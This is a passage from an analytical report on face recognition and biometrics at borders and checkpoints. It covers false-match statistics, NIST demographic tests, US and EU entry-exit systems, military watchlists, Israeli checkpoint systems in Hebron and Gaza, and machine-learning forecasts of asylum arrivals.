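| 1 (a passport) | 0.0001% |
| 300 (a flight's passenger list) | 0.03% |
| 10,000 (a large watchlist) | 1% |
| 1,000,000 (a large database) | 63% |

For small galleries, the chance of at least one false match is very nearly *N* × *f*, where *N* is the number of records and *f* is the false match rate per comparison. If *f* is one in a million, a search of a million records produces one false match on average and has only a 37 percent chance of producing none.

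The formula assumes that comparisons are independent, so that whether a face matches one stranger doesn't affect whether it matches the next. This isn't quite true, because someone whose identical twin is in the gallery will probably match the twin, however small *f* is on average. Some algorithms also break the assumption by design. NIST describes software that adjusts each score based on the rest of the gallery, and software that arranges the templates in a network so that it can skip most comparisons. With some of these algorithms, the false alarm rate hardly rises as the gallery grows.

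Operators can also raise the threshold for a larger gallery, but a stricter setting means more missed matches. To bring a million-record search down to the flight list's 0.03 percent, they would need a false match rate of about one in 3.3 billion per comparison. The 63 percent in the table illustrates how strict the setting has to become and is not a forecast for any working database.

Investigators often use no threshold and instead set the software to return a fixed number of the most similar faces, say eight, for a person to review. If the individual is not in the database, all eight are wrong. The human check is hardest in these cases because the reviewer has to reject the eight people in the database who look most like him.

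The purpose of a search also affects who suffers from its errors. Nearly everyone who boards a plane is on the passenger list, so the usual error is a missed match, and the passenger shows her papers instead. Few of the people who pass a watchlist camera are on the watchlist, so the usual error there is a false match, which affects people the search was not looking for.

### Accuracy in tests and at the border

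The best algorithms are now very accurate, and even average ones are good at one-to-one checks. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* gives a middling example from NIST's March 2026 results. An algorithm from the company Iris ID ranked 112th out of more than 350 at matching border photos with other border photos. With the false match rate set at one in a million, it missed 1.08 percent of genuine matches, which would send about three people on a 300-passenger flight to a manual check.

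One-to-many searches are improving quickly too. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French-owned supplier of biometric systems, reported in August that it had ranked first in NIST's test of searches with border photos, with over 40 percent fewer errors than its 2025 entry. The company has an interest in the comparison, but NIST ran the test.

Boarding is an easier search because the gallery is small. In a 2021 simulation, NIST gave the algorithms an average of six earlier photos of each passenger, and the best algorithm handled 545 of 567 flights without error. Algorithms from at least 18 developers recognised more than 99.5 percent of travellers the first time they faced the camera. Sex and national origin made little difference, although missed matches were slightly more common among women.

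That reassuring result does not extend to false matches in large galleries. For its demographic test, NIST built a gallery of about 350,000 people from border-crossing photos and searched it with high-quality portraits like those in visa applications. It grouped people by sex and by region of birth, as a stand-in for ethnicity. It set each algorithm's threshold so that two in 1,000 searches for East European women who were not in the gallery produced a false match, and kept that threshold for everyone else. Real systems usually use a single threshold too, because they cannot adjust it for each face.

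One algorithm produced false alarms in roughly four in ten searches for East Asian women, about 200 times the rate for East European women. Part of the gap arose because the gallery held about 94,000 East Asian women and only 28,000 East European women, so an East Asian woman had more chances to resemble somebody. After adjusting for those numbers, the rate for East Asian women was still about 60 times as high. With another algorithm, no group's rate was more than three times that of East European women. A border agency can therefore avoid much of the disparity by choosing its supplier carefully.

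False match rates also differ between demographic groups in one-to-one comparisons. At the same threshold, one algorithm falsely matched about one pair in 16,000 among Polish men aged 20 to 35, one in 200 among Kenyan women aged 20 or under, and one in 72 among Nigerian women over 65. NIST found more false matches for Asian and African faces, women, the old and the very young, though with exceptions.

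The same guide gives a toy example of such an algorithm searching a gallery of 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The false match rate is one in 100,000 between women and one in ten million between men. If officers search for 1,000 women and 1,000 men who are not in the gallery, about 180 of the women and eight of the men will match somebody, even though women are a minority of the gallery. NIST advises setting the threshold for the group with the highest false alarm rate. This protects that group but makes the system miss more true matches in every group.

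Critics in Tech Policy Press have faulted NIST for testing on images that are too ideal. At a crossing, the sun may be behind the traveller, or she may be wearing a hat and looking at her children. This criticism is strongest for missed matches. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that poor lighting can underexpose dark skin or overexpose fair skin, and that a camera not adjusted for a very tall or short person photographs the face at an angle. Either problem causes more missed matches, and can affect some groups more than others.

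False matches come mainly from real resemblance between faces and from how developers trained the algorithm, so they occur even with excellent photographs. Poor photos may widen or narrow the demographic gaps, depending on the algorithm, and NIST says that researchers don't yet fully understand why. An agency therefore can't calculate its error rates from a ranking of algorithms. It has to test its own cameras at its own crossings, on the people who use them.

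### The US entry-exit programme

US law requires DHS to record when foreign nationals enter and leave the country, including their biometrics, and to match the two records. Without a reliable record of departures, the government cannot tell which visitors have *overstayed*, or remained after their permission ran out. Congress first ordered an entry-exit system in 1996, and the biometric part is still incomplete at land borders.

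Before an international flight, CBP's Traveler Verification Service gathers photos the government already holds of the listed passengers, from passports, visas and earlier entries. A camera at the airport gate photographs each passenger, and the service searches this small gallery for a match. If it finds one, the passenger boards and the system records the exit. The service can also run one-to-one checks. Biometric Update's *CBP testing facial recognition for in-car travelers at Mariposa port of entry* described a trial of these checks on people in cars at Nogales, Arizona.

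GAO reports that CBP deployed the air segment in 2021 and completed the sea segment, which covers cruise passengers, in September 2025. Both met all four performance requirements. Airlines and cruise lines own and operate the cameras. The land segment has no dates, but CBP plans to start with vehicles entering the country, then pedestrians leaving it, and finally vehicles leaving it. Pedestrians can use much the same technology as air passengers, but vehicles need specialised cameras that can identify the people inside at speed and from different angles.

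A lack of money has been part of the difficulty. In 2015 Congress set aside up to $1 billion from increased visa fees for the programme. The Congressional Budget Office expected the fees to raise about $115 million a year, but they raised about $13 million in fiscal 2025, after two federal courts had stopped DHS from charging the higher fee on visa extensions. The July 2025 budget law provided $613 million, according to programme officials, who plan to use it to start on the land segment and maintain the other two.

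The legal limits have also loosened. DHS's final rule, *Collection of Biometric Data From Aliens Upon Entry to and Departure* (2025), was published in October and took effect on 26 December. EB-5 Insights' *CBP expands biometric exit controls* (2026) explains that CBP may now require any foreign national to be photographed on entering or leaving, and that the rule removed restrictions confining the checks to pilot schemes or particular ports. The rule also ended exemptions from photographs for children under 14 and people over 79. NIST finds more false matches at these ages.

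CBP's latest trial for the land border took place in spring 2026 on the Progreso International Bridge in Texas, where people walk across to Mexico. *DHS Tests Facial Biometrics for Pedestrian Border Exit* (Edwards, 2026) describes how DHS's science directorate invited six companies to demonstrate their equipment in Maryland. The directorate and CBP then picked three systems, two from the US security business of the Japanese company NEC and one from Paravision and AiFi. The directorate also built a replica of the bridge's exit lane so the companies could practise.

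Cameras hung at several heights on the bridge to suit tall and short people. Software built a three-dimensional model of the area, tracked each pedestrian through it and checked whether a picture was good enough to send for matching. It had to work with hats, sunglasses, umbrellas and different walking speeds, day and night. Signs in English and Spanish told US citizens that they could opt out.

Larry Panetta, who directs CBP's biometrics office, said the capture of images had "exceeded expectations in both day and night conditions". This is encouraging because poor images are the main cause of missed matches. But Edwards does not report how often the systems matched those images to the right person. If 5,000 foreign visitors crossed the bridge in a day and the system missed 1 percent of them, 50 people would leave without a biometric exit record. Unless another record showed their departure,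 some who had left on time might later look like overstayers and have trouble getting a visa.

### Europe's Entry/Exit System

The European Union instead uses a single system, the Entry/Exit System (EES), shared by 29 countries. It replaces passport stamps for visitors from outside the EU who come for short stays in the Schengen area, the group of European countries without routine checks at their common borders. On a visitor's first trip, a border guard or a kiosk records her passport details, a picture of her face and four fingerprints. Children under 12 give no fingerprints. A traveller who refuses to provide the biometrics cannot enter.

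The EU's Entry/Exit System (EES) uses both one-to-many and one-to-one comparisons. When a visitor registers, the system runs a one-to-many search of existing records to check whether she is already registered under another name. The gallery it searches grows with every new visitor. When she returns, a one-to-one check against her own file is normally enough. The EES also automatically counts the days she spends in the Schengen area, where most short-stay visitors may spend up to 90 days in any 180-day period. Border guards used to count the days from passport stamps, which were sometimes smudged or missing.

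Member countries began using the Entry/Exit System (EES) in stages on 12 October 2025. Guards kept stamping passports during the rollout because a visitor might arrive through a crossing that used the EES and leave through one that did not. Registering millions of people for the first time took longer than stamping their passports. Queues at Lisbon airport lasted hours, and in late December Portugal suspended the system there for three months.

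The rollout ended in April 2026, and since 10 April the rules have required the EES at every external crossing point. Countries could still suspend parts of it for short periods over the summer when queues grew too long. That allowance was due to end in early September, so by law the EES now applies in full. Its effect on queues should ease as more visitors return already registered, though each summer will also bring many who are not.

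The EES keeps a visitor's file for three years after her last recorded exit, or five years if it has no exit on record. If the system fails to record her exit, she looks like an overstayer and it keeps her data for longer. She has a legal right to ask for a correction, but she may learn of the error only when a guard stops her on her next trip.

### Face searches away from the crossing

In 2025 US immigration officers began using a phone app called Mobile Fortify for face recognition on streets and in car parks. The app is used by CBP and by Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the DHS agency that arrests and deports people from inside the country. An officer points the phone at someone's face, or photographs their fingertips, and the app searches government records. If it finds a match, it can show the person's name, date of birth, nationality and immigration status, including whether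 a judge has ordered their deportation.

The app draws on the Traveler Verification Service, which CBP also uses for boarding. A boarding search covers only the few hundred people expected at that gate, while the records behind the app reportedly include some 200 million images. By the simple formula, limiting false alarms to one search in 1,000 in a gallery of that size would require a false match rate of one in 200 billion per comparison. NEC, which DHS has named as the app's supplier, may well use a more sophisticated search method than the one the formula describes. The photographs are also worse than those taken at a gate, since the person may be frightened, turning away or in handcuffs.

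In a court case about a late-2025 raid in Oregon, an immigration agent testified that the app had returned two different names for the same handcuffed woman, at least one of which had to be wrong. The error came to light because lawyers could question an agent under oath, which rarely happens after a street stop. One case is not enough to estimate an error rate, and DHS had published none for street use by early 2026.

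Even a low false alarm rate matters when officers run many scans. Illinois and Chicago, which sued DHS in January 2026, said officers had used the app more than 100,000 times. If none of the people scanned had been in the database, a false alarm rate of one in 1,000 would have produced about 100 wrong identifications.

An officer could catch many false matches by asking for other evidence. But Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said in 2025 that ICE had told lawmakers it treated an apparent match as a "definitive" determination of someone's status, and that an officer could disregard a birth certificate showing US citizenship. If officers follow that policy, they can act on a false match despite evidence against it, even though a human is still formally in the loop.

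### What agencies gain and travellers give up

Border agencies have a good case for using one-to-one checks against document fraud. A smuggler's client may carry a genuine passport that belongs to someone who looks like her, and inspecting the document won't expose the fraud. People are bad at catching this by eye. In an Australian experiment, trained passport officers wrongly accepted about one in seven photos of a different person. Biometric Update's *CBP biometrics for border entry expand in Texas as imposter apprehended* reported a case in 2021 that the agency could cite in support. Software adds useful information for this task, and an officer can still question the traveller when the software fails to find a match.

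Speed is a more mixed benefit. A boarding match takes seconds, and CBP wants to remove the pause in front of the camera. *CBP seeks walk-through biometric facial comparison at 38 airport terminals* (Kimery, 2026) describes plans to photograph travellers as they walk in Global Entry, a scheme for people the government has already vetted. These travellers have good photos on file, so they are the easiest group to match. Checks can be much slower when most people still have to register, as the queues in Lisbon show.

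Claims about using face recognition to detect overstays need the most care. In October 2026, *CBP verifica la identidad de más de mil millones de viajeros*, an article in the Mexican newspaper El Imparcial, reported that CBP had verified more than a billion travellers by face and detected 600,000 people who had overstayed. That is about six for every 10,000 checks. But a face match only confirms who is travelling. CBP identifies an overstay by comparing dates, which it could often do already with names from passenger lists. The biometric check adds most when someone leaves under another identity, or uses another person's passport to fake that person's departure. Exit cameras also detect overstays only when people are already leaving.

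Critics object first to the lack of real consent. US citizens may ask for a manual check at an airport, but someone who walks past a camera may not realise they could refuse. Foreign nationals generally have no such choice. On the street, according to an internal DHS document about Mobile Fortify, people could not decline a scan, and this applied to citizens too, because an officer doesn't know whether someone is a citizen until after the search.

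How long a photo is kept depends on the person's citizenship and the system used to take it. At crossings, CBP deletes US citizens' photos within 12 hours, according to Biometric Update, and sends those of foreign nationals to a DHS database. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *CBP announces pilot program to collect facial images from certain noncitizens* cites a New York Times report that DHS can keep them for up to 75 years. The internal document on Mobile Fortify, which officers can use away from crossings, set a retention period of 15 years for its photos, including those of citizens.

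A long retention period matters more because agencies find new uses for the data they hold, and because a traveller cannot replace her face as she can a stolen passport. Kimery (2026), in *US House intelligence report urges CBP to use land border biometrics*, reported that the House Intelligence Committee is urging CBP to collect more biometrics at land borders so that it can track travellers and "build profiles". A check that once confirmed whether a passport belonged to the traveller would then help to record where she goes and how often. Mobile Fortify already goes further by applying a matching service that CBP built for travellers to people who may not have been near a border in years.

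## Military biometric databases and checkpoint watchlists

When a foreign traveller gives fingerprints at a US border crossing, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) can check them against records that soldiers collected in a war. The Defense Department has its own biometric database, and DHS holds a copy of most of it in the system it uses to screen people arriving in the country.

Soldiers collect biometrics under different conditions from passport officers. A traveller has usually chosen to make the trip and knows roughly what the check is for, while a man stopped by a patrol in his own village has not chosen the encounter and can rarely refuse an armed soldier. A border agency mainly uses biometrics to check that a traveller is the person in her passport. An army may also use a man's fingerprints to link him to an intelligence file on whom he meets, where he has been and whether he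 has handled a bomb. If a later search returns that file, soldiers may detain him or plan a raid to find him.

The military has a strong reason to collect biometrics. In Iraq and Afghanistan, the people who built roadside bombs wore no uniform and lived among civilians, but they often left fingerprints on the parts. If a bomb-maker later gives his fingerprints at a checkpoint or when applying for a job on a base, software can link him to the device. The DFBA, the US military's forensics and biometrics agency, quotes a retired general who said such techniques remove extremists' "greatest defense - anonymity". Fingerprints can also protect innocent people where many men share a name and few have identity papers, for example by showing that a farmer is not the wanted commander of the same name.

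### One record, from a patrol to a border post

Suppose an American patrol in Afghanistan stops an electrician on a road in 2012. A soldier takes out a handheld device such as the SEEK II, which captures both irises, fingerprints and a picture of the face, according to Defense Systems' *Enemy ID* (2014). Recording these along with the man's name and where the patrol met him is called an *enrolment*.

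The record goes to the Automated Biometric Identification System (ABIS), the department's central database. Software compares the record with those already there, which include prints from bombs, the files of detainees and captured fighters, and the records of people who applied to enter US bases, some of them for jobs. Human examiners decide some of the matches. AFCEA's *Best Operational Success*, an award entry for the centre that runs ABIS, credits these examiners with routinely answering special forces within minutes, so that troops can leave the site of a raid.

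If someone's thumbprint matches one on the tape of a bomb, analysts at the US Army's National Ground Intelligence Center (NGIC) can add that person to the Biometrically Enabled Watchlist. NGIC created the list in 2006 for soldiers who had to decide on the spot whether to hold or release someone. The Department of Defense (DoD) Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of DoD Support to Other Agencies’ Requests for Screening* (2023) explains how the list works. The CIA, the FBI and some foreign governments can also nominate people. The grounds include a probable threat, suspected intent, "circumstantial factors" and suspicious activity. NGIC puts each person in one or more of 52 categories.

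The match shows that the electrician touched the tape, but not that he built the bomb, because he might have sold or lent the roll. His place on the list therefore depends on an analyst's judgement as well as the fingerprint.

The entry is then shared outside the military. Defense Daily described a server that sends every watchlist addition, edit and deletion to IDENT, the DHS biometric database, in real time. More than 50 partner nations may also check people against the list. Ten years after the patrol, the electrician reaches a US land crossing and asks for asylum. An officer takes his fingerprints, IDENT finds the match, and an alert appears.

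The officer sees some basic biographical details and one of three labels, DoD Person of Interest, DoD Detainee or DoD Lookout, which replace the 52 categories. The screen doesn't show why the man is listed. ABIS can search IDENT, but not the reverse. To find out about the tape, the officer has to ask NGIC. A soldier who enrols the same man through ABIS may see his category and a recommended action, but not the evidence.

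### Hits, gaps and low thresholds

At some point in fiscal 2021, according to AFCEA, ABIS had processed 27 million submissions and stored 19.4 million encounters, including 4 million added that year. The watchlist had led to the identification of more than 400,000 "bad actors" since it began, and to more than 8,500 "actionable matches" that year. This is roughly one match for every 470 new encounters.

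Like Anduril's count of incursions, these figures cover only successes, and a match counts as a success even if the listing was unjustified. They also don't show how many wrongful detentions the database prevented, the part of the military case that most needs evidence.

The system can also fail to raise an alert. During the evacuation of Afghans in 2021, the military did not share about 10 percent of ABIS data with IDENT. Some of the data came from foreign partners who had forbidden sharing it, and some were prints from bombs that had not yet been linked to a name. Biometric Update reported that in 2024 the DHS inspector general repeated a finding that border officers could not reach all the biometric data in ABIS. Badly formatted responses had earlier disrupted sharing with DHS and the United Kingdom, according to the Department of Defense's *IOT&E Report on the DOD Automated Biometric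 Identification System (ABIS) Version 1.2*.

A watchlist can also include too many people. NGIC officials told the DoD Office of Inspector General that US forces in Afghanistan had used a lower threshold for listing people, out of caution. The lower threshold is easy to defend at the gate of a base, where someone listed by mistake may lose a day's work. But the same entry can come up at that person's asylum interview, where much more depends on it and nobody present knows how low the threshold was.

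The Army has since rewritten its rules on how soldiers collect, store and share biometrics. *Biometric Program and DoD Biometric Data Management* (Zavada, 2026) announced the new regulation, which took effect on 21 July 2026 and is meant to protect the privacy and civil liberties of the people enrolled. But the announcement also credits biometrics with "certainty of identification", which no matching system can provide. Its link to the regulation works only with a military access card, so the people in the database can't use it to find out what protection they have.

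### Afghanistan before and after August 2021

The US biometric database in Afghanistan included people who worked with coalition forces as well as suspects. Biometric Update's *Biometric data privacy could be life or death in Afghanistan* cites the journalist Annie Jacobsen, who reported that the Pentagon had hoped to collect biometrics from four in five Afghans. Collecting this widely makes military sense because a fingerprint from a bomb is useful only if its owner is in the database, but it requires nearly everyone to give up their fingerprints so that soldiers can find a few people.

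When Kabul fell in August 2021, officials used the same records to help decide who could fly to the United States. Military personnel enrolled about two-thirds of the evacuees at bases overseas and checked them against ABIS. CBP enrolled the rest and checked them only against IDENT, so it missed any records the military had not shared. By December 2021, NGIC had found at least 50 evacuees already in the United States whose military records indicated potentially significant security concerns. None of them had been on the watchlist when they were enrolled.

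Many others were on the watchlist but posed no national security threat under US immigration law. A listing therefore did not automatically keep anyone off a flight. Two centres, one in CBP and the other responsible for counterterrorism intelligence, had to clear each person. Their analysts had access to the files and could clear someone on the list after reviewing the reasons for the listing. The person taking the fingerprints could not override a match.

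Getting off the list is harder than getting on it. The agency requesting removal has to explain why the original grounds no longer apply, and NGIC tries to get the agreement of whoever nominated the person. Even a report that the person has died normally needs biometric confirmation. Agencies handle all of this among themselves. The US Privacy Act lets people see and correct federal records about themselves, but it covers only citizens and permanent residents, so an Afghan who is neither has no such right. Removal also leaves the person's biometrics in ABIS, where a later search can still find them.

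NGIC removed some evacuees from the watchlist, and the DoD Office of Inspector General thought it had done so carelessly. Of 92 records the auditors reviewed, 20 cited a rule that applies only to "US persons", mainly citizens and permanent residents. Analysts had also removed people with non-violent criminal records, and people who had failed a preliminary credibility test but then passed an interview. There were too many cases for the senior analyst to review them all properly. The auditors were concerned that some of these people should have stayed on the list. But the removals also suggest that some of the original entries were weak, and that nobody had rechecked them until the evacuation made it necessary.

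The Intercept reported that the Taliban had seized handheld devices called HIIDE, which hold iris scans, fingerprints and biographical details and can connect to large central databases (cited in National Security Archive, 2021). Seizing the devices did not by itself give the Taliban the ABIS database, which is an American system. A former special operations soldier told The Intercept that they might need outside help, perhaps from Pakistan, even to read the devices.

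Donor-funded Afghan government systems may have been the greater danger. Human Rights Watch's *New Evidence that Biometric Data Systems Imperil Afghans*, published in March 2022, reported that the Taliban controlled identity and payroll systems containing fingerprints, iris scans, photographs, occupations, home addresses and relatives' names. A payroll is close to a list of people who worked for the old government. Human Rights Watch thought the Taliban might already have used such data against some of them.

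It is less clear whether the Taliban could search the data. Input's *Taliban utilizes leftover biometric data to monitor Afghans* quoted testimony from a former Afghan commander, who described a Taliban biometric check that found no match and called himself "very lucky". The check may have failed because the Taliban lacked the right data, because he was not in it, or because the equipment didn't work. Biometric Update's *Evidence of Taliban attempting biometric searches leaves data access unclear* is cautious, as its title suggests. It is reasonable to conclude that the Taliban tried to identify people this way, but not that they could do it reliably.

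A scan that once helped an interpreter get through an American gate could now identify him to the Taliban as a collaborator with US forces, and he could not safely ask them to delete it.

### Colour codes in the West Bank

The Israeli army uses biometrics to control movement inside territory it occupies. In the part of Hebron known as H2, about 33,000 Palestinians live under Israeli military control alongside about 850 Israeli settlers. Only Palestinians have to use the checkpoints there, which they pass through to reach work, school or a doctor rather than to cross a border.

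Amnesty International's *Automated Apartheid* (2023) described three systems. *Wolf Pack* is a database of Palestinians in the West Bank that records their photographs, relatives, permits and number plates, and whether they are wanted by the authorities. *Blue Wolf* is a phone app that lets soldiers on patrol scan a face and see this information. *Red Wolf* recognises faces at checkpoints and, Amnesty thought, very likely uses the same data.

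Much of what is known comes from soldiers who spoke to Breaking the Silence, an organisation of Israeli veterans. A sergeant who served in Hebron in 2020 described being ordered to collect ten faces on patrol. He would greet someone, ask for an identity card and take a photograph. He said nobody ever refused, because "They can't say no." According to other testimonies cited by Amnesty International, the app ranked units by the number of faces they captured, the top scores passed 1,000 a week, and commanders gave prizes. A soldier in such a contest does best by photographing whoever is easiest to stop, whether or not there is any reason to suspect them.

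The sergeant believed the purpose was control, but his account also supports part of the military case. His unit looked up a man's photograph before arresting him, and without one the soldiers didn't know whom they were looking for. A photograph should make soldiers less likely to arrest the wrong brother, but that doesn't seem to require photographing everyone on the street.

About ten cameras at the checkpoint photograph each person who enters, and the soldier's computer shows the person's face and a colour. The table combines one soldier's account of Red Wolf to Breaking the Silence, Amnesty's findings, and Asharq Al-Awsat's *Israel Using Facial Recognition Surveillance in Palestinian City*, which describes Blue Wolf using testimony from six soldiers.

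| Result | Red Wolf, at a checkpoint | Blue Wolf, on a phone |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Do a security check, then open the turnstile | Let the person go |
| Yellow | Phone the liaison office for instructions | Detain the person and consult a superior |
| Red | Lock the turnstile and call for an arrest | Arrest the person |
| No record | Add the face and identity number | Collect the person's data |

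To show red, the system has to complete three steps of the chain: identify the person, find an assessment that someone made earlier, and turn it into an order. *Algorithmic State Violence*, a scholarly article on Hebron, describes the assessment as a security rating that Wolf Pack holds for each civilian. The soldier at the turnstile may not know who assigned the rating or why.

In the Red Wolf testimony, the soldier had some control over who passed through his checkpoint, although Amnesty warned that such decisions could be automatic, with no room for a person to intervene. Even when the screen was green, he pressed a button to open the turnstile, and he chose what security check to carry out first. But his discretion was mostly limited to delaying people the system had cleared. When the screen was yellow, an office decided by phone, and when it was red, there was a fixed procedure.

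He also said he had never seen a red result, because wanted people used other ways through. He attributed yellow results to a computer bug. Nearly everyone was green or had no identity document, and he turned back the people without one. This is only one soldier's account, but if his experience was typical, the checkpoint caught almost no wanted people and mainly added to a database of people whom nobody wanted to arrest.

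A resident who is given the wrong colour in the database has little chance of changing it. The Israel Security Agency, the domestic intelligence service, shares control of the information and helps determine whom to arrest, so a soldier who knew that an entry was wrong could not correct it. An activist in Hebron told Amnesty International that residents did not know what soldiers could see about them, could not go to court to change the rules, and had no influence on the system.

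The army has never officially confirmed that it uses face recognition this way, although it made an instructional video about Blue Wolf. Amnesty did not approach Israeli officials during its research, citing the risks, and received no reply to a letter it sent shortly before publication. The Times of Israel's *Israel increasingly using facial recognition to track Palestinians* reports that when the findings came out, the army told reporters it carries out "necessary security and intelligence operations". Israel rejects the accusation of apartheid.

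Face recognition has a clearer benefit at the crossings from the West Bank into Israel. In *Israel Uses Controversial Technology To Screen Palestinians In The West Bank*, Estrin describes watching labourers look into a small camera at about five in the morning and get through faster than before, which matters to people who make the trip every working day. Using the camera isn't free consent, however, because a labourer who needs the job has to get through the crossing.

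### Gaza's wartime checkpoints

After the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, Israel invaded Gaza. Its army began using face recognition on people fleeing the fighting, whose alternative to being scanned was to stay in a combat zone. That November, the UN's humanitarian office reported that soldiers at checkpoints were ordering displaced people to show identity cards and undergo what looked like a face scan. The Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at the US military academy, published an analysis that called these checkpoints "areas of involuntary biometric collection".

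Asharq Al-Awsat's *Israel Deploys Expansive Facial Recognition Program in Gaza* carried a New York Times investigation based on interviews with Israeli officers and others who knew the programme. Military intelligence ran it with software from Corsight, an Israeli company, and with Google Photos, and used it to pick faces out of crowds and grainy drone footage. Its aims included finding people with ties to Hamas and, early in the war, finding the hostages. An officer said the software had at times wrongly flagged civilians as wanted militants. Three of the people interviewed said they had come forward because they thought the programme was a misuse of time and resources.

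The people the system flagged included the Palestinian poet Mosab Abu Toha. In mid-November 2023, he was heading for Egypt with his family when soldiers took him out of the line at a checkpoint on Gaza's central highway. According to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on harm involving AI, the system had identified him as a man on a wanted list. Officers held him for two days, during which he was beaten and interrogated, and then returned him to Gaza without explanation.

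The report describes his case as a software misidentification, and soldiers said the software performed poorly on grainy images and partly hidden faces. But without an explanation, he could not know whether the software had matched him to the wrong person or an analyst had listed him on poor evidence. These errors need different remedies. Comparing the two photographs again might reveal a false match, but it would not show that a correctly matched person should never have been listed. It is also unclear whether the soldiers who stopped him saw any reason for the flag, or could have let him pass.

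Interrogation seems to have been the only check on the match, and it came after Abu Toha was detained. Nothing in the account suggests that he could have asked to be taken off the list, or that he was removed from it when he was released. His arrest was likely to attract attention because he is a published writer. The mistaken detention of someone less well known might never be recorded, so we can't use the known cases to estimate how common such errors were.

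In November 2026, the Jerusalem Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims* summarised a Guardian investigation based on leaked documents and military sources. According to the investigation, an army department that keeps photographs of Palestinians from Gaza and the West Bank sent 3.5 million of the images to an Amazon data centre near Tel Aviv in the early months of the war, to use the company's face-recognition service. The army had routinely photographed people at checkpoints, including those displaced by Israeli air strikes.

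The army told the newspaper that it does not comment on contracts or services related to its operational needs. Amazon's cloud division told The Guardian that it has no "visibility" into what customers run on its servers. People whom soldiers photographed on the road south therefore cannot learn from either statement whether their pictures are still stored or what a match could lead to.

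## Predicting crossings, threats and suspicious travellers

A watchlist covers only people already under suspicion. Governments also want information they don't have on file, such as how many migrants will arrive next month, whether an armed group is preparing a raid, or which car on a highway is carrying drugs. Officials and vendors call all of this "predictive intelligence", although the problems have little in common.

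A *forecast* estimates a total, such as how many Syrians will ask for asylum in Germany over the next four weeks, without identifying individuals. A *warning* is a judgement that a particular event, such as an attack, may be about to happen. A *risk score* rates a single traveller or vehicle. Forecasters have years of regular figures to learn from and soon see how far off their estimates were. Systems that score travellers have data on millions of crossings, but the truth is known only for the few people whom officers searched. Analysts who warn of attacks have almost no past cases to learn from.

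### Forecasting arrivals

European governments were unprepared for the large numbers of asylum seekers who arrived in 2015 and 2016, and EU institutions have worked on forecasting since. *Forecasting asylum-related migration flows with machine learning and data at scale* (Carammia, Iacus and Wilkin, 2022) describes a system developed by researchers at the EU's asylum agency and the European Commission. It predicts, up to four weeks ahead, how many people from each country of origin will claim asylum in each European country.

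The system uses data from each stage of the journey. It counts 240 types of event in the country of origin, such as fighting or economic trouble, from the world's news reports, and weights each type by how likely it is to make people leave. It also tracks Google searches there on 17 topics, including passports and the names of possible destinations. The later stages are covered by detections of irregular crossings at the EU's external border and the share of asylum decisions in destination countries that grant protection.

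Each pair of countries gets its own model, which the system refits on the previous 12 months of data as it moves forward. The method, called an *elastic net*, chooses a weight β for each input so as to make this sum as small as possible:

*Σ(actual claims − predicted claims)² + λ₁ Σ|β| + λ₂ Σβ²*

The first term penalises errors in predicting the past year. The λ₁ term pushes the weights of unhelpful inputs to zero, and the λ₂ term spreads weight across inputs that rise and fall together. Without the λ₁ and λ₂ terms, a model with hundreds of inputs and only about 52 weeks of data could almost always fit the past year by chance.

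Carammia and colleagues tested the system on the weeks from April 2017 to September 2019, giving it only data that would have been available at the time. Its average error in predicting asylum claims by Syrians in Germany was 7 percent, against 15.2 percent for a standard method that extrapolates from past claims alone. For Afghans across Europe in the four weeks after 30 December 2018, the system predicted 3,445 claims and the standard method predicted 2,826. The actual number was 3,424.

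That Afghan forecast was hard because asylum offices partly close over Christmas, so the figures drop and then rebound. The system predicts how many claims officials will register, and office capacity limits that number. This helps an agency plan staff and beds, which is the purpose the EUAA, as the asylum agency is now called, gives for the model. The forecasts are a less reliable guide to how many people are travelling.

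The system also typically adapts to abrupt changes only after a short delay, though these are when governments most need notice. Sometimes the figures don't show the change at all. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, EU countries offered Ukrainians temporary protection, so most had no need to claim asylum. Population Europe pointed out that a warning system that tracked only asylum claims might therefore have raised no alarm.

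Arrivals are harder to forecast for a whole year than for a shorter period. A 2024 package of EU migration laws requires the European Commission to publish a projection of arrivals every autumn. The projection helps the Commission decide which member countries are under pressure and can call on the others for money or relocations. *Supporting Migration Policies with Forecasts* (Bosco, Minora and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for making this projection that combines a neural network with expert judgement. The network learns from the monthly detections that Frontex, the EU's border agency, has published since 2009. Analysts then add a number for how busy they expect each route to be, with 0 for low, 0.5 for unusually high and 1 for extreme. The method produces a lowest and a highest total for the year.

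The researchers tested the method on 32 overlapping 12-month periods for each of five routes. They simulated the experts' input from what had actually happened, at three levels of precision, instead of consulting real experts. The table shows in how many of the 32 periods the true total fell inside the range.

| Route | True level, averaged over each half-year | The same averages, rounded to 0, 0.5 or 1 | True level for every month |
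|---|---|---|---|
| Western Mediterranean | 30 | 25 | 31 |
| Eastern Mediterranean | 28 | 31 | 32 |
| Central Mediterranean | 22 | 23 | 26 |
| West African | 20 | 19 | 23 |
| Western Balkan | 19 | 10 | 18 |

These results overstate how well the method works, because in every version the model received a rough description of the future it was supposed to predict, whereas a real analyst might wrongly expect a quiet year. Neighbouring test periods also share 11 of their 12 months, so the 32 results for a route are far from independent. In the Western Balkans, the predicted range missed the true total almost half the time, even when the simulated experts were right about every month.

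Bosco and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to sudden changes. Since 2020, detections on the West African route have risen by up to a hundredfold, to levels absent from the network's training data. Analysts can enter a number above 1 to make the model predict beyond its past data, but the forecast then depends heavily on their guess. The evidence supports using these forecasts to plan reception places in ordinary years, with a reserve for unusual ones.

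The United States has trouble estimating even past crossings. DHS uses a statistical model to estimate how many people have entered unlawfully, but it has not assessed the model since developing it in 2016, according to findings by the congressional auditor that HSToday published in 2026. Crossings have changed enormously since then. Unless officials know roughly how many people got through, they can compare a forecast of crossings only with the number of people agents detected, so they can't tell whether the forecast was accurate.

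The same forecast can help one agency prepare beds and another plan patrols. The US Army intends its model for the Mexican border to help with patrols. Forecasting has caused less controversy than scoring, mainly because neither of these uses singles out individuals.

### Scoring travellers and vehicles

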